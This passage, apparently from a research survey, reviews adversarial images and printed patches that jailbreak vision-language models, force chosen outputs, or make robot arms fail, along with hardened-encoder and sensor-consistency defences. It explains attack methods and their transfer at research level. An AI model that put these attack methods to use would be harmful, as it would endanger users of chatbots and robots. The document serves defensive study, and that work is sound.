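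Zhang and colleagues conclude that Titan may be partly based on CLIP, or that the combined method may work on unrelated encoders. The 12-point gain is weak evidence for the first possibility, since CLIP could provide a useful starting point even if Titan's encoder were only distantly related to it.

### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether one image could jailbreak many VLMs, making them give help that their developers had trained them to refuse. They used more than 40 open models, including 18 that they built themselves. They adjusted an image, letting each pixel take any value, until the attacked model was likely to give harmful answers to a whole set of requests. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful the answers were and how useful they were to the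 requester.

The search succeeded on every model it attacked, and each image worked for many different requests. But images made on one model had little or no effect on any other, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model. Images made on groups of eight models jailbroke all eight but failed on every model outside the group. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one, which suggests that the search had far more freedom to change the image than it needed.

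Transfer appeared only between models that were almost copies of each other:

- Three models had the same starting weights as the attacked one, including those of the layers that connect the image encoder to the language model, but their training included extra data. Harmful answers rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model.
- Images made on a model after one pass through its training data worked partly on slightly later versions of it. After three passes, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.
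- Using eight near-copies as surrogates brought success on most victims close to the maximum.

One near-copy resisted even the adversarial images made with the eight surrogates. It had the same encoder and initial weights as the others, but its developers trained the connecting layers alone before training them together with the language model. The other models' developers trained both together from the start.

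These failures deserve a lot of weight because the study covered many models and deliberately made transfer easier. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite independent tests in which two earlier image attacks transferred poorly. They do not claim that transferable jailbreaks are impossible, and they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated searches. The success rate of misleading images on GPT-4o rose from 9% to 95% after researchers improved the search for them, and jailbreaks might improve in the same way.

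### Why a false picture transfers more easily than a forbidden answer

When an altered image has the same embedding as a picture t, different models will describe the altered image in the same way only if they describe t in the same way. They do this when t is a photograph of a dog, because their developers trained them all to recognise dogs. M-Attack benefits from this because it moves an image's embedding towards that of a real picture.

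A jailbreak image doesn't have to resemble any real picture. The attacker optimizes it to produce whatever features push one particular language model towards a harmful answer, and nothing in another model's training makes it respond to those features in the same way. Two models with the same encoder receive the same features from the image, but their connecting layers transform them differently. This would explain why the model with separately trained connecting layers was so resistant. Schaeffer and colleagues also think these layers play a critical role.

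Safety training is a less likely explanation for the failed transfer. In the same experiments, models with and without it took a similar number of steps to jailbreak, and images transferred no better to the models without it. The Bard study, which didn't involve forbidden text, suggests the same conclusion. Its attack on embeddings succeeded about twice as often as its attack on the sentences that complete models produced.

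*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports a similar contrast in ordinary image classifiers. Changes to the input pixels transferred from one classifier to another, while changes made directly to a classifier's internal features mostly did not. Different models take the same pixels as input, but each has its own internal features. A language model receives an image as internal features, so an image jailbreak may resemble an attack on those features. A text jailbreak consists of words that other models can also take as input, and some text jailbreaks have transferred to commercial models.

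Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the size of the search space matters too. A text jailbreak of 20 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 160,000, has about 10¹⁰⁴ possible forms. Their images had 786,432 colour values with 256 settings each, so the number of possible images has about 1.9 million digits. With so many possible images, a search can easily find one that works on the eight models used in the search for reasons that don't apply to any others.

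Some jailbreaks avoid the problem by attacking only the encoder. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes an early example, *Jailbreak in Pieces* (Shayegani and colleagues, 2023), in which one image worked with several text prompts. According to Kim and colleagues, that attack moves an image's embedding towards that of a chosen target picture. In principle, this hides the harmful part of a request in the image, where a text-only filter would miss it.

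Such an attack relies on the model misidentifying one image as another, so it should transfer more like M-Attack than like the jailbreaks that failed. That limits the attack too, because a model that would refuse to help with the real target image should also refuse the disguised one.

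## Adversarial patches against robot arms

A vision-language-action model (VLA) can use the same encoders as a chat model, but it outputs movements. When an adversarial image misleads it, the arm ends up in the wrong place and the model has to plan its next movement from there. Researchers usually attack VLAs with adversarial patches, because an attacker can print one and place it near the robot without changing the robot's software.

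### From image features to movements

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes a model with seven billion parameters, trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. At each step, the model takes one camera image and an instruction such as "put eggplant into pot". *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) explains that two image encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, each produce a list of numbers for each of 256 small squares of the image. OpenVLA joins the two lists for each square, and a small network converts the result into input for the language model Llama 2. Llama 2's output specifies seven numbers that set how far the gripper moves and turns and whether it closes.

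Because language models produce tokens, OpenVLA divides the usual range of each number in a movement command into 256 equal steps and gives each step its own token, according to *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025). If sideways movements range from −2 to 2 centimetres, neighbouring tokens differ by about 0.16 millimetres, and an error of 12 tokens moves the gripper about 2 millimetres too far.

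A single 2-millimetre error hardly matters. Over 50 steps, random errors of 2 millimetres to the left or right typically add up to about 14 millimetres, and the model can correct them because the next picture shows where the arm is. A patch that stays in view can shift the arm in the same direction at every step, for a total of 100 millimetres, and it also corrupts the pictures the model uses to correct errors.

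In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) used full access to OpenVLA's weights to make adversarial patches. Their UADA patch makes each movement as different as possible from the correct one, while UPA attacks only the gripper's change of position. TMA steers the arm towards a movement the attacker chooses. The patches reduced success on simulated tasks by up to 100%.

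An attacker can make an effective patch without using the whole model. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes EDPA, a patch made using only the encoders and connecting network. It moves the image's features away from their original values and changes how well they match the words of the instruction. In tests on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of ten tasks, OpenVLA normally failed 12% to 48% of attempts, depending on the set, but failed every attempt with EDPA in view. UADA, which uses the whole model, caused failure rates of 92.5% to 99.6%.

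This fits the shared-encoder argument, but the attacker had access to OpenVLA's own encoders. Training on robot data had already changed these encoders, so the result doesn't show that the attack would have worked with access to only the public SigLIP and DINOv2.

### One patch for several models

In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu and colleagues made a patch on one OpenVLA model and tested it on models whose weights they had not used. Their method is called UPA-RFAS, and the patch covers about 5% of the picture. During the search they kept changing its position and angle so that it wouldn't depend on exact placement. The search combines four aims:

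- The patch should move the picture's features far from their original values and turn them in a new direction.
- It should still do this when small, invisible changes to each picture work against it. These changes imitate a surrogate that has learned to resist attacks.
- It should draw the language model's attention away from the relevant objects.
- Its own features should resemble common command words, such as "put" or "left", more than the instruction the robot has received.

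Most of the effect came from the change in features. In one test, the complete patch left the victims with a success rate of 61.5%. Dropping the aim of changing features raised the rate to 85.75%, while dropping any one of the other aims raised it only to between 62.25% and 63.5%. Each figure comes from 400 simulated attempts, so a difference of one or two points could be chance. It is a little surprising that the invisible changes helped so little, since images made on FARE, a hardened CLIP, transferred much better between chat models than images made on ordinary CLIP. Using invisible changes to imitate a hardened surrogate may not work as well as using a real one.

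Patch size mattered much more. The victims' success rate fell from 79.75% when the patch covered 3% of the picture to 20.75% when it covered 10%.

### What the 65% match between models can prove

Lu and colleagues expected the patch to transfer because a linear map from one model's visual features to another's explained about 65% of the variance. They write the victim's features for a picture x as

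g(x) = z(x) A + e(x)

Here z(x) is the surrogate's features, A is the linear map and e(x) is whatever the map gets wrong. If adding the patch changes these by Δg, Δz and Δe, then

Δg = Δz A + Δe

The map stretches some directions more than others. Let σ be its smallest stretch factor, and suppose the error never changes by more than ε. The victim's features must then move by at least

|Δg| ≥ σ |Δz| − ε

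If σ = 0.5, ε = 2 and the patch moves the surrogate's features by 10, the victim's features move by at least 3. If σ is 0.1 instead, the bound is −1, which is no guarantee, since a distance can't be negative.

The proof is sound, but Lu and colleagues measured neither σ nor ε, and their evidence suggests that σ is tiny. They conclude that the two models share a "low-dimensional subspace", meaning that the features agree in relatively few of the many directions in which they can vary. The map should shrink the remaining directions to almost nothing, and a single such direction is enough to bring σ close to zero. Suppose the map multiplies shifts in one direction by 0.9 and shifts in another by 0.01. Ignoring errors, a shift of 10 in the first direction moves the victim's features by 9, but the bound guarantees only 0.1 because it must also hold for the second direction. A patch can still transfer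 well if it moves the features in a shared direction, but the bound does not guarantee that it will.

The error term is probably not small either. A map that explains 65% of the variance leaves a typical error of about 59% of the features' normal spread (the square root of 0.35). The map may fit even worse on patched pictures, because the search makes their features as unusual as it can. Some shifts in the features also won't stop the robot from completing its task. The measured transfer rates are therefore much better evidence than the bound.

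### Copies of one checkpoint and a different family

Most of the models attacked in these tests were copies of OpenVLA that developers had fine-tuned with an improved method called OFT. Unlike the original, these copies can also take images from a camera on the robot's wrist, and they output movements directly instead of choosing tokens. Developers trained one copy on all four sets of LIBERO tasks and four others on one set each. Lu and colleagues also tested π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence with a different design and different training data.

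| Victim | Success without a patch | Best earlier patch | UPA-RFAS, made from simulated pictures | UPA-RFAS, made from real pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one copy for all tasks | 98.25% | 41.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, four specialised copies | 97.00% | 60.75% | 43.50% | 61.50% |
| π0 | 92.00% | 88.50% | 86.00% | 83.50% |

The patches in the table's earlier columns also came from simulated images. Those in the last column came from recordings of a real robot. Lu and colleagues call this the "physical" setting, but the attacked models still ran in the simulator.

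Fine-tuning weakened the attack but did not come close to removing it. The attack had little effect on π0, whose success rate fell by 6 to 8.5 points. Some of that drop may come from covering part of the picture, because Xu and colleagues found that patches of random noise lowered π0's success rate by about 5 points. π0 is not especially robust, though. When they made EDPA patches on π0's own encoder, its average failure rate rose from about 15% to 46%. They put a separate patch in each of its two camera views, so the comparison with UPA-RFAS isn't exact, but it suggests that π0 resisted UPA-RFAS mainly because it differs from OpenVLA.

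The evidence from physical robots is thin. Lu and colleagues tried the patch on three tasks, three times each, and the robot failed every time. But a robot that could complete 28% of such attempts would still fail all nine about one time in 20. Lu and colleagues suggest that real robots are harder to attack because real scenes are more cluttered and the arm smooths out some of the bad commands.

### Making the model lose track of its own arm

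Patches that researchers had designed only to spoil movements often came to look like parts of a robot arm. Xu and colleagues suspect that the encoders have overfitted to arms, since robot datasets are fairly small and an arm takes up much of nearly every picture. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) turned this observation into an attack in *VLA-Hijack*. To reach for something, a VLA has to work out where its own arm is, so an arm-like patch can give it a false starting point. If the gripper is 10 centimetres to the left of a cup and the patch is 20 centimetres to the right of it, a model that mistakes the patch for its gripper will move left, away from the cup.

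VLA-Hijack changes the features of the real arm until the model no longer recognises it. It also makes the patch's features resemble those of a real arm and of words such as "robot" and "claw". Both parts are necessary. Without the first, the attack lost nearly all of its effect on other models, presumably because they could still recognise the real arm.

Fu and colleagues made a patch using one OpenVLA model and tested it in LIBERO on three other versions of OpenVLA and on two other model families. The table shows the average failure rates.

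| Victims | No patch | Random noise | UADA | VLA-Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, three other versions | 28.7% | 33.5% | 96.2% | 99.9% |
| UniVLA, four versions | 5.1% | 6.9% | 18.4% | 73.6% |
| CronusVLA, four versions | 8.3% | 9.6% | 12.7% | 21.1% |

With a patch made from real pictures instead, the failure rates for the three families were 99.8%, 73.5% and 17.8%. The paper's headline figure for this test is the average, 63.68%, which is not close to any of them. The older patches averaged only 18% to 21%, less than the 23% from simply pasting in a picture of a robot arm.

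Results also varied within a family. With the patch from simulated pictures, one version of UniVLA failed every attempt and another failed only 25% of attempts. In the opposite direction, patches made on UniVLA made OpenVLA fail 78% to 96% of the time, while CronusVLA still failed less than 20% of the time. Fu and colleagues chose these families because they produce movements in different ways, but their encoders may still be fairly similar, and the strong transfer between OpenVLA and UniVLA may depend on that similarity.

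### Checking the camera against the joints

A patch can change where the model sees the arm, but it can't change the readings of the sensors in the arm's joints. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, use this to detect attacks. From the joint angles, the arm's known shape and the camera's position, they calculate which squares of the picture should contain the arm. They then compare the encoder's features for each square with typical features of the robot and of the background, which they collected from clean pictures. This gives every square a share p_k of the total evidence for a robot. If d_k is the distance from square k to the nearest square where the arm should be, the mismatch is

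D = √( Σ_k p_k d_k² )

If 99% of the evidence lies where the arm should be and 1% lies one square away, the mismatch is 0.1. If a patch eight squares away attracts 10% of the evidence, the mismatch rises to about 2.5.

When the mismatch exceeds a threshold, the defence finds the squares outside the arm that contribute most to it. It hides these squares from the rest of the encoder, a few at a time, until the mismatch falls below the threshold or the defence reaches a limit on how much it may hide. The defence doesn't require retraining the model or collecting examples of attacks.

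The defence flagged 97.8% of attacked pictures for OpenVLA and 93.8% for π0, and wrongly flagged 1.7% and 0.9% of clean ones. At 1.7%, a task of 200 pictures would have three or four false alarms. These seem to do little harm, because each hides only part of one picture and success without an attack hardly changed. The following table shows average success on the four sets of LIBERO tasks. Wang, Li and Xu made each model's patches on one set and used them on all four. They also pasted in a picture of a second robot arm.

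| Attack | OpenVLA, no defence | OpenVLA, defended | π0, no defence | π0, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 68% | 92% | 92% |
| VLA-Hijack | 2% | 62% | 21% | 89% |
| UPA-RFAS | 0% | 63% | 76% | 92% |
| EDPA | 0% | 62% | 82% | 92% |
| Picture of a second arm | 4% | 60% | 45% | 83% |

The second arm is the most informative case. Because it looks natural, detectors that search for strange textures or unusual features did little better than guessing in most tests, but the joint check still caught it reliably.

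They also tried the defence on a real arm that had to put a toy duck in a bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts without a patch and in 5 of 20 with a UPA patch. With the defence running, it detected the attack in all 20 attempts, and the arm completed the task in 16 of them.

Wang, Li and Xu tested two attacks on OpenVLA that were designed to evade the check, both based on UADA. One also optimized the patch to preserve the features of the real arm, and the other to keep the mismatch low. The more weight the search gave to evading the check, the less damage the patch did, until it was no worse than random noise. This is encouraging, but UADA works largely by confusing the model about its arm. An attacker could instead change how the model sees the cup but not the arm, and the researchers acknowledge that their check would not catch this. It would probably also miss a written word that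 makes the robot pick up the wrong object, or a backdoor whose trigger doesn't affect how the model sees the arm.

The check also depends on knowing exactly where the camera is. Turning the camera by 5 degrees produces a mismatch that the detector usually flags. That is useful for maintenance, but an operator can't tell from the mismatch alone whether someone has planted a patch or bumped the camera.

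### How much comes from the encoder and how much from the checkpoint

For the VLAs in these tests, a shared checkpoint is much more dangerous than a shared public encoder. UPA-RFAS cut the success rate of one fine-tuned copy of OpenVLA from 98% to 6%, but π0, whose image encoder also started out as a SigLIP, lost at most 8.5 points. Knowing only that a robot model contains SigLIP therefore seems to help an attacker fairly little.

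However, a checkpoint includes its encoders. EDPA needed only the encoders and the connecting network, and most of UPA-RFAS's effect came from changing the features. Much of what the copies inherit may therefore be a weakness in OpenVLA's encoders, including any weakness they acquired from training on pictures of robot arms. None of these studies tested this directly by making a patch on the public SigLIP and DINOv2 and trying it on OpenVLA.

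World action models, another kind of robot model, learn to predict how a scene will change as well as how the robot should move. Some reuse a public encoder that was trained without captions to compress pictures so that another network can rebuild them. In *TAPDreamer*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested such models directly with a patch they made using only this encoder and six pictures from one task. In LIBERO, the patch cut FastWAM's success rate from 97.65% to zero, while a patch of random noise left it at 81.45%. The same patch reduced two versions of another model, DreamWAM, to 1.45% and 1.00%. On a real arm that had to put a banana in a bowl, FastWAM's success rate fell from 92% to zero and DreamWAM's from 80% to 20%, with 50 attempts in each condition.

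A patch covering 6.5% of the picture can do this because attention inside the encoder spreads its effect. Before the attention layer, less than 1% of the change in the features lay outside the patch's area, but afterwards about 71% did. UADA and UPA-RFAS patches, which researchers had made on VLAs, did little more harm to FastWAM than random noise. FastWAM still succeeded in about 76% of attempts with them, five or six percentage points less than with noise. An attacker can therefore disable several robot models using only a public encoder they share, provided the models use it in the form the attacker downloaded.

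The *TAPDreamer* patch depends on its position in the picture. When the researchers moved it to another corner without recomputing it, FastWAM still succeeded in at least 93.5% of attempts. The attacker therefore has to know where the patch will appear in the camera's view, and a small change in the camera's position might spoil the attack.

Some attackers need neither the encoder nor the checkpoint. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes patches that an attacker makes by sending pictures and instructions to the victim model and observing the movements it predicts. A private encoder would not stop this attack, but denying outsiders access to the model's predictions would make it much harder.

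## Replacing the shared encoder with a hardened one

A shared encoder passes its flaws on to every system built on it, but it can pass on a repair in the same way, provided the repaired version reaches the people who use the old one. Suppose E is the original encoder, and someone trains a new version E′ so that E′(x′) = E(x) for every slightly altered version x′ of an image x. Then

h(E′(x′)) = h(E(x)) for every h.

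Replacing the encoder works for the same reason the attack does: the models built on it depend on its output. If a hardened encoder gave an altered photograph the same output that the old encoder gave the original, a chat model would describe the altered photograph as it used to describe the original, and its developers would not have to retrain anything after the encoder. Real encoders only approximate this match, so they should be judged on how close they come and how much ordinary performance they lose.

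Schlarmann and colleagues altered COCO photographs to mislead OpenFlamingo, then gave them to LLaVA-1.5, which has the same encoder but a different language model. LLaVA's caption score fell from 115.5 to 25.5. When they replaced its encoder with a hardened one, trained to resist adversarial images, LLaVA scored 115.9 on the same photographs. However, if the hardened encoder is public, an attacker can download it and search for new images that deceive it, which is a much harder test than these photographs.

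### From TeCoA to FARE

Adversarial fine-tuning has two alternating steps. The developer searches for the small change to a training image that does the most harm, then adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce that harm. TeCoA, the first method to do this for CLIP, uses labelled photographs from ImageNet. If s_k(z) is the cosine similarity between an altered photograph z and the text for label k, and y is the correct label, TeCoA reduces

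max over z of −log [ exp(s_y(z)) / Σ_k exp(s_k(z)) ]

where z can be any version of the photograph within the perturbation budget. The encoder learns to pick the right label even for the worst of these versions.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two problems with this loss. It uses only the texts for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so training can badly distort how images match any other text. On a dataset of car models, TeCoA lowered CLIP's accuracy on unaltered photographs from 77.9% to 37.9%. The loss also ignores the length of an embedding. Training could change the stop-sign photograph's embedding from (4, 3) to (8, 6) without affecting any similarity score, but LLaVA's connecting layers would then receive numbers twice as large as those they were trained on.

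Their own method, FARE, uses no labels or texts. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, E, and trains the new encoder, E′, to reduce

L(x) = max over z of |E′(z) − E(x)|²

The new encoder E′ should give an altered image z the same embedding that the original encoder E gave the clean image x. Because x is itself one of the allowed versions z, a small loss also keeps E′(x) close to E(x), so the new encoder can replace the old one without retraining the language model or the connecting layers.

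In the earlier example, an attack moved the stop sign's embedding from (4, 3) to (4, 0.64), which gives a loss of 2.36², or 5.57. Suppose fine-tuning reduces the loss to 0.01. Every version of the photograph within the budget then has an embedding within 0.1 of (4, 3), and by the inequality for cosine similarities, no score can change by more than 0.04. "Stop sign" originally scored 0.16 higher than "fire hydrant", so it still scores higher.

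The loss does not guarantee this for images unlike those used in training. FARE was also trained on ImageNet photographs, and its accuracy on satellite images fell from 62.6% to 18.3%, slightly below TeCoA's. The argument for VLMs is also incomplete, because Schlarmann and colleagues computed the loss only for CLIP's summary embedding, while LLaVA reads the features of every patch. Early experiments with all the features used more memory and did not improve results, so the case for simply swapping the encoder depends more on LLaVA's test results than on the formula.

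Fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP. It made two passes through ImageNet, or about 2.6 million images, which is 0.02% of the 12.8 billion that CLIP processed in training. Each image required roughly eleven times as much computation because of the ten-step search for its altered version.

### What LLaVA-1.5 gains and loses

Schlarmann and colleagues trained encoders with each method at two perturbation budgets, 2/255 and 4/255, and put them into LLaVA-1.5. The table shows the model's average score across two captioning and two question-answering tasks. The attacks were untargeted and used the whole model, including the hardened encoder.

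| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | No attack | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

The stronger version of FARE lowered LLaVA's normal score by about 15%, and the weaker version by about 7%. With the stronger version, accuracy fell from 74.5 to 68.3 on general questions, but from 37.1 to 27.6 on questions about text in the picture, perhaps because reading small letters depends on fine detail that training made the encoder less sensitive to. LLaVA also became worse at judging whether an object was in the picture. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed and invented objects, fell from 84.5 to 76.3.

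The hardened models still do badly under attack. At 4/255, LLaVA keeps 40% of its own normal score with the stronger FARE and only 28% with the weaker one. If average score were all that mattered, switching to the weaker version would help only when attackers had altered more than about a fifth of the images, and few systems face anywhere near that many.

The case for switching is much stronger when the attacker wants a particular answer. In a separate test, the researchers tried to make LLaVA output one of six chosen sentences, such as advice to sell one's stocks, and counted only exact matches as successes. With the original encoder, all 150 attempts succeeded at 2/255. At 4/255, none succeeded against FARE trained at 4/255, and three succeeded against the weaker version. This was a serious attempt to break the defence, since the search ran for 10,000 steps per image and a 500-step search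 was much less successful.

The two results are consistent. An attacker can spoil a caption by pushing the features in any harmful direction, and the hardened encoder still allows some movement. To produce an exact sentence, the attacker has to reach a particular and unusual set of features, which may lie outside the remaining range. FARE therefore offers a lot of protection against fraudulent links in a chatbot's answers, but less against attacks that simply make a robot fail.

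FARE gives partial protection against jailbreak images. With an unaltered image, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 harmful requests using the original encoder and 13 using FARE. An adversarial image at 16/255 raised these counts to 24 and 15, and one at 64/255 raised them to 36 and 23. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that better attacks might be more effective.

### What gets past a hardened encoder

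Protection against targeted attacks weakens quickly beyond the budget used in training. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with six target sentences, trying each on ten images. Against the stronger FARE, one of the 60 attempts succeeded at 8/255, but 65% succeeded at 16/255, the budget used in most attacks on commercial models. Only 26.7% succeeded against TeCoA at 16/255, but Wang and colleagues suspect that LLaVA was relying less on the image with this encoder, since its captions under weaker attacks were the least accurate of any hardened model's.

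A perturbation budget also does not cover large changes confined to one part of the view. In Huang and colleagues' tests, hardened encoders lost their advantage over ordinary ones when attacked with adversarial patches.

Printed words may work better against a hardened encoder than a standard one. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested encoders on 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading words attached. The hardened CLIP models were right only 31.6% of the time, less often than standard CLIP. SigLIP 2 had the best overall results across their tests. Fine-tuning against tiny pixel changes doesn't train an encoder to ignore a large, legible word, and if it also weakens recognition of the object, the word has more influence on the result. The sticker that fooled the simulated household robot would probably still work if the robot used a hardened encoder.

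Hardened encoders also have trouble with difficult, unaltered photographs. ImageNet-A contains ordinary pictures that older classifiers got wrong, though people recognise about 90% of them. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 identified 70.8%, the weaker FARE encoder 40.6% and the stronger one 23.7%. A robot will encounter cluttered rooms and odd viewpoints every day but may never be attacked, so this loss could easily outweigh the benefit of hardening. The loss is also easy to miss, because FARE's accuracy on the standard ImageNet test falls by only a few points.

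Some weaknesses come from how developers choose the training attacks. TeCoA trains on images altered to match a single phrase less well, "a photo of a" followed by the label. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, made such images for six kinds of animal and scored them again using fuller descriptions, for instance of a platypus's bill. Only 64.8% of the altered images matched these descriptions less well than the originals had, and the share fell to 28.6% when separate parts of the image were also compared. Many of the attacks had exploited the phrasing more than they had hidden the animal, so they are too weak to train an encoder well. An attacker can instead lower an image's average similarity to many descriptions at once. Training CLIP on attacks of this kind raised its accuracy under attack by at least 3.85% over earlier methods, on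 average across 15 datasets.

Mei and colleagues' results with FARE suggest that publishing a hardened encoder also gives attackers a better surrogate. Developers who adopt FARE gain protection, but those who keep their old encoders may become slightly more vulnerable.

### Better fine-tuning or a new start

Later fine-tuning methods mostly change the training data. According to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), hardening CLIP on a classification dataset departs too far from its original training, which weakens the encoder and limits how well its robustness carries over to new tasks. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses better text than class names to guide the training.

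The improvements on unaltered images are modest. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) compares its method, TRAG, with seven others after fine-tuning on captioned web images. TRAG was between 1 and 7.5 percentage points more accurate than FARE in ten of eleven comparisons on unaltered images, and FARE was slightly more accurate in the other.

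*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) still hardens CLIP's image encoder once and uses it in LLaVA for classification, captioning and question answering, because hardening a model separately for each task would take too many resources. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) hardens CLIP's text encoder. When an attacker changes one character in a news article, the hardened encoder raises CLIP's classification accuracy from 44.5% to 63.3%. This text encoder can be paired with FARE's image encoder.

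Wang and colleagues used much more compute to train a new CLIP, called ΔCLIP, on adversarial images from the beginning. Their training data was a public collection of about a billion web images with both original and machine-written captions. To save time, they used small images and short attack searches for most of the training, and switched to larger images and a budget of 8/255 only at the end. Training still took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. They then trained LLaVA on the new encoder, and in one version trained LLaVA itself on adversarial images as well. The table averages their results on the same four tasks as before. Their test images were different, so the figures for FARE differ slightly from the earlier ones.

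| Encoder in LLaVA | No attack | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 77.3 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.5 | 30.9 | 17.9 |
| ΔCLIP | 79.4 | 62.9 | 45.0 |
| ΔCLIP, with LLaVA also trained on attacks at 8/255 | 70.6 | 61.5 | 50.3 |

With ΔCLIP, LLaVA lost nothing on ordinary images and kept 79% of its score under a 4/255 attack. This is the best evidence so far that robustness need not reduce normal performance much. Some of the improvement must come from ΔCLIP being a larger network than the one FARE started from and taking larger images. However, ΔCLIP's accuracy on satellite images was 37.8% without an attack and 5.0% at 4/255, which is lower than FARE's.

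Training LLaVA on attacks as well lowered its performance on clean images by nearly nine points and helped only at the larger budget. It reduced successful targeted attacks at 16/255 to two in 60. The attack images began to show readable fragments of the sentence the attacker wanted, so the attack partly amounted to writing the message on the picture, where a person could notice it. The same training failed completely when Wang and colleagues tried it on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP.

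Unlike FARE, ΔCLIP does not reproduce the old encoder's embeddings. Anyone who adopts it has to retrain at least the connecting layers, as Wang and colleagues did for LLaVA. It therefore suits future systems better than those already in use.

### Defences that act when an image arrives

Other defences leave CLIP's weights unchanged and modify each incoming image. Xing and colleagues proposed a counterattack that takes an image x, adversarial or not, and searches for a change δ within 4/255 that moves the embedding f(x + δ) as far as possible from f(x). The attacker chose where an adversarial image's embedding lies, so moving it away may allow CLIP to recognise the object again. The search needs no labels or training, but it runs the encoder several times for every image.

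*Backdoor as Probe* compares this counterattack with seven other defences, including the paper's own, which edits one layer of CLIP. The table shows a few of the accuracies.

| Defence | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 0.6% | 93.4% | 1.1% |
| Counterattack | 54.7% | 35.8% | 94.1% | 18.4% |
| R-TPT, another earlier method | 71.2% | 60.0% | 90.2% | 82.1% |
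| *Backdoor as Probe* | 65.9% | 60.7% | 93.2% | 53.7% |

Results this good need checking against adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence. In Su and Balogh's tests, the counterattack gave almost no protection against them. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), which builds on the same idea, acknowledges that existing defences of this type remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

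Tests of a defence can easily go wrong, as happened with *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025), which tried to clean the embedding instead of the image. Its faster version makes ten corrections that move the embedding towards that of the unfinished phrase "a photo of a". This took only 1.14 times as long as ordinary CLIP, compared with 28 times for a version that uses a generative model and more than 6,000 times, or 2.2 seconds per small image, for DiffPure, an older method that regenerates the pixels. The faster version appeared to classify 72.6% of attacked ImageNet photographs correctly at 4/255, far more than any hardened encoder, and 76.3% of clean ones.

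The researchers later found the mistake and published corrected results. An adaptive attacker has to calculate how changing a pixel affects the result after all ten corrections. One setting in their software had left out part of that calculation, so the simulated attacker followed misleading gradients. When they retested with a gradient-free search, the faster version's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 3.3%, down from the 91.1% they first reported. The generative version still averaged about 59% across 13 datasets against the gradient-free search, but fell to 0.1% when the attacker used an approximation of the missing gradients.

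They also found that the faster version of the defence had excellent clean accuracy because it hardly changed the embeddings, which is also why it failed to protect them. The gradient of a cosine similarity is always at right angles to the embedding, and the corrections were so large that each one swung the embedding far to one side and the next swung it back. After ten corrections, the embedding ended up close to where it had started.

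Hardened encoders are less exposed to this kind of error because they process an image in one ordinary pass, which makes the attacker's gradients easy to compute correctly. FARE's 26.3 is much lower than a claimed 72.6%, but it was measured against an attacker who had the hardened weights. A defence that processes images as they arrive may still be worth adding against attackers who don't know about it, if the system can tolerate the delay.

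### Hardened encoders in robots

Xu and colleagues have tested the approach on a robot model, though only in simulation. They hardened OpenVLA's encoders against their own EDPA patches with a loss very similar to FARE's:

½ |E′(x) − E(x)|² + ½ |E′(x with patch) − E(x)|²

E is the encoder inside the finished OpenVLA. The first half of the loss trains it to keep the embeddings of clean images where they were, and the second half trains it to move the embeddings of patched images back to those same positions. The training used every intermediate patch from the attacker's search and restarted the search regularly, so that the encoder did not just learn to recognise one pattern. The researchers then put the encoder back without retraining the rest of the model. The table averages the failure rates on the four sets of LIBERO tasks.

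| Patch in view | Original encoder | Hardened encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random noise | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% |
| UADA | 97.4% | 78.3% |
| UPA | 97.4% | 61.4% |

The hardened encoder performed slightly worse on clean images, and the robot learned to handle a patch of random noise almost perfectly. Adversarial patches still made it fail most of the time. On the longest tasks, it failed at least 87% of attempts with any of the three adversarial patches in view, compared with 49% without a patch. The protection also depends on which encoder an attacker uses to make the patch. Patches made on the old encoder are an easier test than patches made on the hardened one, and a determined attacker would try to get the hardened encoder's weights.

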